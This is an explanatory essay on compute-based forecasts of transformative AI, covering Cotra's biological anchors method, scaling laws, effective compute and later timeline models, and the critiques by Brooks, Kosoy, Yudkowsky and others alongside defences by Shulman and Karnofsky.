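# Critiques of compute-centrism in forecasting transformative AI

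## How a compute-based forecast arrives at a date

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of when it will arrive use the same method. The forecaster estimates how much computation, or "compute", it would take to train such a system, projects how much AI developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the year when the affordable amount first exceeds the required amount. Compute-centrism means making compute the main variable in a forecast and expressing other inputs, such as better methods, as adjustments to it.

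Compute-based forecasting is older than today's AI industry. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all predicted when human-level machines would arrive by estimating when computers would match the number of operations per second in a human brain, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a recent forecast of the same kind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system of that size, which is a far larger quantity. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Most critics of compute-centrism have targeted this report, usually known as Bio Anchors. Some related forecasts use much the same arithmetic to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work, instead of transformative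 AI.

### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, not counting those used to run it afterwards. The totals are so large that forecasters think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

For a language model there is a simple way to estimate the total. The model consists of N parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and it trains on D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute C is then approximately

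C = 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change in response takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was the state of the art when Cotra was writing, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

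What does a developer get for the money? A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. The error in question is usually pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where E is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The constants A, B, a and b come from training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve.

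Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used such fits in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They found that both should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and by the Chinchilla rule its compute would have been better used on a model of about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

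The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up as a way to minimise loss for a given amount of training compute. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in one of the paper's three fits, but their corrected version still came out near 20. Developers now commonly depart from the rule on purpose, because it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users often does better to train a smaller model for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The formula C = 6ND still gives the FLOP in such a run.

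Methods also improve, so the same number of FLOP achieves more each year. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. Cotra relied on a measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition models until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months.

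Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If methods in 2025 are ten times as efficient as methods in 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^26 FLOP of 2020-effective compute. This combines spending, hardware and algorithms into a single quantity that a forecaster can extrapolate like any other trend.

### The requirement in Bio Anchors

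A scaling law relates compute to loss, but nobody knows the loss at which a model would transform the economy. Forecasters therefore need another way to estimate the compute requirement, which is the training compute that would suffice for transformative AI given the algorithms of a stated year. Cotra estimated it from biology, for 2020 algorithms, and expressed the result as a probability distribution.

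The core of the estimate has four steps. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each firing around once a second, which suggests roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Comparisons suggest that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, so Cotra added a factor of ten and assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per second. Based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra also assumed that the number of examples a model needs grows as its parameter count raised to a power of about 0.8, which gives around 10^13 examples for a model this size.

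The remaining unknown is how long each example lasts. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, H: roughly, how many seconds of the model's experience go by before it gets one useful piece of feedback. The formula is

training FLOP = (FLOP per second) × (H seconds per example) × (number of examples)

With the central values, this is 10^16 × H × 10^13, or 10^29 × H. Using full distributions instead raises the central estimate to about 10^30 × H, the figure given in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long blog post explaining the report. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible and called H the biggest source of uncertainty. The report splits the range into short, medium and long horizons and treats each as a separate hypothesis.

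Three more hypotheses skip some or all of that chain. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because models of the day already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra estimated this at 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, treating the typical ancestor as something like a nematode worm. The genome anchor keeps the scaling formula but replaces the parameter count with the much smaller amount of information in human DNA.

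| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Rough centre (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human upbringing, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | parameters as few as the genome's, long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback over hours or days | 10^34 to 10^35 | 30% |
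| Neural network, long horizon | feedback over months or years | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | above 10^41 | 10% |

Each weight is the probability that its anchor best describes the smallest sufficient training run. The weights are judgements, and Cotra wrote that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

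Cotra made one further correction before combining them. Some of the distributions, the lifetime anchor's above all, put real probability on amounts of compute that companies could already buy in 2020. If so little were enough, Cotra reasoned, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least earned a great deal of money on the way to one. So the report sets the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and discounts everything between 10^23 and 10^27 on a sliding scale. About 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability went in this step, and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. (The centres in the table are from before the cut.)

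### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the calculation is about supply, and it has three moving parts.

- **Spending.** The most expensive published training run when Cotra wrote was AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, at about $1 million. The report has the largest run reaching $1 billion by 2025 and then doubling every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.
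- **Price.** One dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The report has the price halving every 2.5 years.
- **Algorithmic progress.** Cotra slowed the 16-month halving from image recognition to one every two to three years for most anchors, on the grounds that researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no one has yet managed to train a model for.

The compute affordable in a given year is that year's spending multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress lowers the amount of compute that transformative AI requires. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of the probability distribution over required compute that lies below the affordable amount.

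On these assumptions, the largest run in 2040 costs about $180 billion and buys around 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 2.5 years, so after twenty years that run is equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP using 2020 methods. This is above the central estimates for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and about equal to the one for the genome anchor. It is still one or two orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight.

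Astral Codex Ten gives the published results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These dates are for when the training run becomes affordable. Transformative AI itself could arrive later if suitable data is scarce or regulation intervenes, or earlier if there is a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancel out and rounded the median to 2050. Other summaries differ by a few years. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay account by Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gives a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

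A stripped-down version of the sum makes the logic easier to see. Suppose that the requirement is exactly 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, and start from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23. The gap is a factor of about 3 × 10^11, or 11.5 orders of magnitude. Suppose too that effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes to the forecasts of the time. A 3.6-fold increase is 0.556 orders of magnitude, and 11.5 divided by 0.556 is about 21 years. The crossing comes in 2041. (Growth since 2020 has in fact been closer to 10.7-fold a year by the same account, which would shrink the wait to about 11 years.)

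At this pace, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds less than two years, so an error of a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only about five and a half years. Nobody expects a training run to use 10^35 physical FLOP, which under the Chinchilla rule would take a model with nearly 30 quadrillion parameters. The figure is the compute that would be needed with 2020's methods, and the forecast assumes that better methods will reduce that requirement over the two decades.

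Bio Anchors puts its median a decade later than 2041 mostly because growth slows. If spending doubles every two years while the price of a FLOP and the compute requirement each halve every two and a half, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and 11.5 orders of magnitude take 29 years instead of 21. Under the report's settings, spending also reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. After that it can rise only as fast as GDP, which Cotra assumed would grow 3% a year, and growth in effective compute drops to about 1.8-fold a year. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, an essay on the most demanding anchor, notes that algorithmic gains in the model stop after about 45 years and price gains after about 50, leaving only economic growth. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, even evolution's 10^41 FLOP would be within reach by about 2052, but the model doesn't give that anchor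 a 50% chance until around 2090.

The width of the distribution also matters. Cotra reserved 10% of the probability for compute requirements beyond the evolution anchor, and assumed that in those cases transformative AI would not arrive this century. The six anchors share the other 90%, so affordable compute has to cover five ninths of their distribution before the total probability reaches 50%. The 10% reserve, together with much of the evolution anchor, also keeps the curve from rising above about 80% by 2100. The exotic anchors have limited influence on the median because the low-compute and high-compute ones shift it in opposite directions. Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the answer.

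### Later models

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy took over Cotra's distribution for the requirement and rebuilt the supply side. It splits effective compute in the largest training run into a product,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

so that the growth rate of the whole is the sum of the three growth rates. Davidson's main addition was feedback. As AI takes over some of the work of improving software and chips, those improvements come faster, which makes the AI better, and so on. Davidson also asked how far apart in effective compute two milestones lie: AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. The best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The feedback and a higher ceiling on spending were among the changes that brought the median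 for AGI forward from 2053 to 2043, with the requirement left as it was.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, kept effective compute in its December 2025 model but dropped the comparison with the brain. It sets the compute requirement by extrapolating a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI can complete about half the time. The modellers pick a horizon that would mean AI could do all of a company's coding, and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms.

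Basing the compute requirement on benchmarks instead of brains ties it more closely to things people can observe, but forecasters still have to guess what benchmark performance corresponds to the capability they are forecasting. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Model in August 2026 because they say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and one based on those companies' revenue. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR reduces the same model to a few parameters and finds that its conclusions mostly hold. The two key uncertainties METR names are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute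 relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

By November 2026 the modellers were relying on more direct evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI itself. They all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

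### What critics attack

Forecasts of this kind combine three claims. A critic can reject any one of them and accept the others, and many do.

A compute-based forecast assumes that compute is the scarce input, so the crossing date is informative only if the other ingredients are ready when the compute is, or soon after. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that if someone could afford the computing power to train a model on the key tasks by brute force, transformative AI would probably follow. He also notes that training takes researchers and experiments as well as chips, and that someone has to find a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at tasks such as scientific research, which might be prohibitively hard. In that case, the compute could be affordable for years without being enough to produce transformative AI.

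Compute-based forecasts assume that a single number can state the training requirement. Cotra's distribution spans more than fourteen orders of magnitude, but it is still a distribution over that one number, and it assumes the number exists. Davidson's version of the assumption, written for Open Philanthropy, is that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with it and design the run. Critics may doubt that any amount would have been enough. Or they may accept that some amount would be, but object that the total leaves out too much, because the same FLOP could produce very different systems depending on the data and the kind of training. The modellers have begun to share this concern. In a note to their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues call the idea of training compute as a single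 number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

**Better ideas act as a multiplier on compute.** Effective compute has a clear meaning only if a new method does what more chips would have done, at a lower price. Davidson's report states that software progress "merely decreases" the compute needed, and that AGI in its framework comes from scaling up and improving current approaches, with no new algorithmic paradigm. The multiplier matters because software contributes most of the progress towards AGI in most simulations by the AI Futures Project. It can fail if a method is scale-dependent, meaning that its advantage over the older one grows with compute, because a factor measured on small models is then wrong for large ones. It can also fail if there is a paradigm shift, a change of method large enough that the old method's compute requirement may no longer apply. Refining an estimate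 of that requirement would then not improve the forecast.

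## The case for putting compute first

Defenders of compute-based forecasting argue that forecasters should model compute first and most carefully, though few of them think compute is all AI needs. They give four grounds: the history of AI research, the measured returns to larger training runs, the link between compute and total investment, and the use of a compute requirement as a limit on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive.

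### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin.

Sutton's reason is the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats the available computation as fixed can improve a system mainly by building in human knowledge of the problem, and in the short run this always helps. But computation gets cheaper so fast that, in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a simpler method that can use more of it outperforms the knowledge-based system. By then that system's performance has levelled off, and its complexity tends to make it harder to scale up.

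Sutton's examples come from games and perception. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding it. Learning mattered more in Go than in chess, because the programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. Vision researchers spent years on hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes before neural networks replaced them.

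Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, but both are very broad families, and he doesn't predict which method within them will win. In speech recognition, for example, hidden Markov models, the statistical method that won in the 1970s, later gave way to deep learning. Someone who had learned Sutton's lesson in 1980 would have been right to bet on computation, but would not have known which method would succeed or how much computation it would take. (Sutton himself later doubted that large language models were the right method to scale.) All of the cases also involve tasks with a clear measure of success and either a simulator or a large stock of recorded examples, so they can't show whether the pattern extends to running a company or a laboratory.

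The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the successful methods Sutton cited relied heavily on human ingenuity that Sutton hadn't counted. Convolutional networks, the great success of machine vision at the time, work well because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and the training regime, and they collect and label the examples. One network trained for driving read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, a mistake no human would make, because humans know that stop signs are red. A bigger training set might fix that, but then the people who assemble it are supplying the knowledge. Brooks concluded that we should count everything a solution requires, including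 human ingenuity.

Later developments have weakened parts of this reply. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network without built-in convolutions could match the best convolutional ones if it trained on enough images. Brooks also thought that slowing progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical, but developers responded by spending more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings on AI trends.

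Brooks's point about data has held up much better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data and on the practice environments in which models learn. So Sutton may well be right that methods relying on computation win out, but that doesn't establish when transformative AI will arrive, because the human work that has moved into data and training design also takes time and isn't included in a count of FLOP.

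### Measured returns to scale

Sutton's evidence is a handful of episodes, and a sceptic could pick others. Defenders have also had measurements since 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law in training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Forecasters have nothing so regular for the number of researchers or the quality of their ideas.

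Loss isn't what they want to forecast, though, and individual benchmarks are a poor substitute because models soon reach the top of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fit uses no information about compute. Even so, when they plotted the resulting capabilities against the logarithm of training compute, the points rose in roughly a straight line.

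To find the slope, Ho and colleagues took three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with its own fixed training recipe, and fitted

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training FLOP and b reflects the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute with unchanged methods adds about 0.39 to capability. GPT-5 scores 1.05 higher than the original GPT-4, so a developer relying on compute alone would have needed roughly 500 times as much to cover that distance.

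Not all of these numbers support the case for compute. The best available models were improving by 0.55 a year, and the central estimate is that better methods would have delivered about 0.3 of that without extra compute, leaving a little under half for scale. The slope is very uncertain because it differs across the three families. The plausible range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so scale might account for most of the progress or for a tenth of it.

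Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give scale a much larger role. They took 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and related each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects, to its training compute, its release period and its developer. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

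where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. They estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies those odds by about 2.2.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in their last, training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress in methods added 0.7 and the developer's own techniques added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

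Compute explains less of the variation in scores away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32%, and two models from the same developer can differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period.

The frontier result also depends on which models are used to estimate the slope. When Mertens and colleagues look only at the larger models from major developers, β drops to 0.47. At that value, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for about 70% of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, rather than all of it. The compute figures for some of the big commercial models, including GPT-4.5, are outside estimates, but scale remains dominant when those models are excluded.

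A more serious limitation is that the study excludes reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These models have driven progress at the frontier since late 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the capability score above, has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a return to compute, taken from Epoch's work, of about 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a developer relying on scale alone would have to increase training compute almost ninefold every year to gain 14 points a year.

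Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Defenders of compute-based forecasting can fairly reply that reasoning models also use a lot of compute, both in reinforcement learning and while they answer, and that a better total would include it. There is too little public data to check this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, but it plots progress against time instead of compute, and those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming.

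### Compute as a stand-in for investment

Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI forecasting for many years, made a different argument in an online discussion of Bio Anchors. He said that progress depends on compute, human research effort and serial time, meaning steps that have to happen one after another, and that a forecast would ideally use all three. But compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of the field and research labour by only a few, so he argued that compute deserves most of the modelling effort.

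Shulman also attributes much software progress to hardware. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that would have been pointless on smaller machines. A record of spending on compute therefore reflects some software progress as well as the chips themselves.

This reasoning needs very little biology. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the compute requirement lies somewhere between GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the evolution anchor's 10^41, and spreads the probability evenly over the 17.5 orders of magnitude between them. While effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, each year covers 0.556 of an order of magnitude and so gets about 3% of the probability. If growth slows to 1.8-fold, each year gets about 1.5%. Shulman therefore puts more weight on the years of rapid scale-up, and less on later years if investment stagnates.

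Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the comparison of growth rates doesn't support the conclusion. Her point is easiest to see in symbols:

capability(t) = f(A(t), C(t)), with dA/dt = g(L(t))

Here A is the stock of algorithmic knowledge, C is compute and L is research labour. Even if L stays constant, A keeps growing, because researchers keep making discoveries that build on earlier ones. To put compute first, a forecaster needs to know how much capability depends on A, and can't work that out from the growth rate of L alone. Kosoy asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let a chatbot in the style of Eliza, a pattern-matching program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

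Shulman agreed that if compute and labour had risen in perfect step, the record couldn't show which of them contributed more. But other evidence can separate their effects, such as experiments that run old and new chess programs on old and new machines, or the effects of shocks like the arrival of general-purpose computing on graphics chips. Shulman thinks this evidence tends to show that hardware contributed more of the improvement, particularly if software that depends on new hardware is counted as a hardware contribution. The answer therefore depends in good part on whether a new method is classified as an idea or as a way to use more compute.

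Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tested how far software gains depend on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, the main innovations of the period accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than another tenfold. Most of the rest could come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the transformer, which replaced the older LSTM design, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

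If that's right, much of the apparently steady stream of ideas was a couple of ideas that helped more as training runs got bigger. This supports Shulman's claim that software follows hardware. It also partly supports Kosoy, since the same chips would have achieved much less without the transformer. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

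Whitfill and colleagues build a forecast on the strong version of this idea. They assume that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows as well. This relationship has been applied to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth continues at about its recent pace until 2028 and then slows.

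The proxy describes spending reasonably well. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* covers Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and at all three, compute costs more than all other expenses combined. But most forecasts use only the compute of a single training run, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that most research compute goes to other things. This doesn't distort the forecasts as long as the final run's share stays about the same.

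Compute would fail as a proxy for AI progress if developers got that progress from something other than chips, most obviously data. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains why capabilities kept rising while training compute barely grew, and METR calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. A forecaster tracking only FLOP would have expected less progress than there was.

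A shift towards labour would cause a similar problem. By one estimate, Anthropic's headcount has been growing about threefold a year, close to the fourfold growth in its compute spending. Compute still works as a rough index of total effort as long as the two rise together. But Shulman gave compute priority because labour grew far more slowly, and this is no longer true at Anthropic.

### A bound on the date

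Holden Karnofsky's defence, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes the most to the critics. He accepts that compute probably isn't the only major obstacle, and doubts that anyone will build transformative AI as the calculation assumes, through one enormous run of blind trial and error on the hardest tasks. He expects narrower systems to earn money, attract talent and generate data, and to broaden step by step until some combination of them can automate enough research to be transformative. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter.

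Karnofsky would still be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. By then, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt once. They would also have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts something so drastic.

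| Year | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

The logic works like a race between routes. If brute force becomes feasible in year T₀, and other methods become feasible in years T₁, T₂ and so on, then transformative AI becomes possible in

T = min(T₀, T₁, T₂, …) ≤ T₀

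A breakthrough can only bring the date forward, so a critic who expects a cheaper method to arrive before anyone pays for the giant run agrees with the bound. This is an advantage over a point forecast, which a new method would make wrong.

However, the inequality holds only if brute force would work, which requires several assumptions. First, some amount of compute within the projected range has to be enough, with methods not too far from current ones. If scaled-up networks would stall short of the goal, T₀ never comes and there is no bound. Second, developers need suitable data and training environments by the time they can afford the chips. Karnofsky relies on the intervening decades and strong commercial incentives to provide these, which is plausible, but a calculation about compute can't show it. Third, someone has to keep funding the compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI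 compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Because these assumptions might fail, the bound is soft, and the method gives no comparable limit on how early transformative AI could come. Karnofsky relied on judgement for that. He saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within 15 years, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. That 50% ceiling now looks too low, given that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. This doesn't undermine the later limits, but they can't help a reader in 2026 choose between 2028 and 2040. Karnofsky wanted them for the broader question of whether to take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century in history.

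## The case that knowledge sets the date

Karnofsky's bound depends on compute eventually making up for not knowing how to build a mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that nobody knows how much compute building a mind would take at any given stage of understanding, and that no forecast can produce a date without this number. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote the essay as a dialogue between himself and imagined versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

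### Three factors and one graph

The argument has four premises:

1. AGI becomes possible once the available hardware reaches the amount people need, given what they know at the time about building minds.
2. Hardware has a record that a forecaster can graph and extrapolate.
3. Nobody has a comparable graph of knowledge, and nobody knows how much hardware AGI needs at any particular level of knowledge.
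4. Ignorance of any one of these three factors is enough to spoil the date.

If they are all true, extrapolating hardware can't tell us when AGI will arrive. In symbols, the date T is the first year in which

H(T) ≥ R(K(T))

where H is the available hardware, K is the state of knowledge, and R(K) is the hardware that someone with that knowledge would need. Bio Anchors has a curve for H and guesses for the rest.

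Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who in 1988 put the human brain at about 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow. Moravec had predicted H almost perfectly but assumed that R would equal the brain's speed.

The example is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo checked Moravec's book and found that 2010 was the date for a $10 million supercomputer with enough power. Moravec expected the same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and human-equivalent machines in about 40 years, or around 2028. As of 2026, that is a remarkably good forecast. It may have been luck, since Moravec couldn't have foreseen today's enormous training runs, but it doesn't show that the method always fails.

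The fourth premise is also too strong. A forecaster can know very little about R and still learn something about T, because hardware and methods improve exponentially. Effective compute has lately grown by roughly one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, being wrong about the requirement by a factor of ten billion moves the date by ten years. A ten-year error is large for anyone deciding what to do in 2027, but a forecast accurate to within a decade still has some value.

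This reply works only if the guess about R bears some relation to its true value. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an estimate made by multiplying five guessed inputs. If each input is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one input has no bearing on the real quantity, care with the other four doesn't help, and neither does averaging several such inputs, as Cotra did with the anchors.

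Shulman made his case for giving compute priority in a reply to this essay. He objected that its argument slid from the claim that hardware isn't the only factor to the claim that it isn't the dominant one. He added that users of Cotra's framework can enter their own views about software by changing the anchor weights or the yearly rate of progress.

Figures that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI let us partly check who was right about the size of the factors. Physical compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, and better methods made each unit of compute 3.0 times as effective each year. Measured in orders of magnitude, hardware and spending supplied 54% of the combined growth and methods supplied 46%. Hardware's lead is therefore small, unless you also credit it with the software that new chips made possible.

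The same figures show that people can graph some of what Yudkowsky thought they couldn't. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. However, those rates describe how fast the compute needed to reproduce existing results falls. Nobody has observed R for AGI at any level of knowledge, and the 2030 date still takes R from Cotra's anchors. I therefore think the three-factor argument is a good objection to the compute requirement and a weaker one to extrapolating algorithmic progress.

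### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that the anchors have no bearing on R by comparing computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that neurons and transistors use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks brains and AI systems also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we know less about it.

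The lifetime anchor would give a very different result if it were based on energy instead of compute. By a rough calculation, a brain running at 20 watts from birth to age 32 uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 230 times as much. But GPT-3's training compute, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, was only about a third of Cotra's estimate for the same 32 years of human brain activity.

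Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved systematically as its useful power consumption rose, if insect-like abilities appeared at around insect-like levels of power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. The scaling laws support this for the first condition, because loss falls predictably as FLOP increase, regardless of which chips are used or how much electricity they draw.

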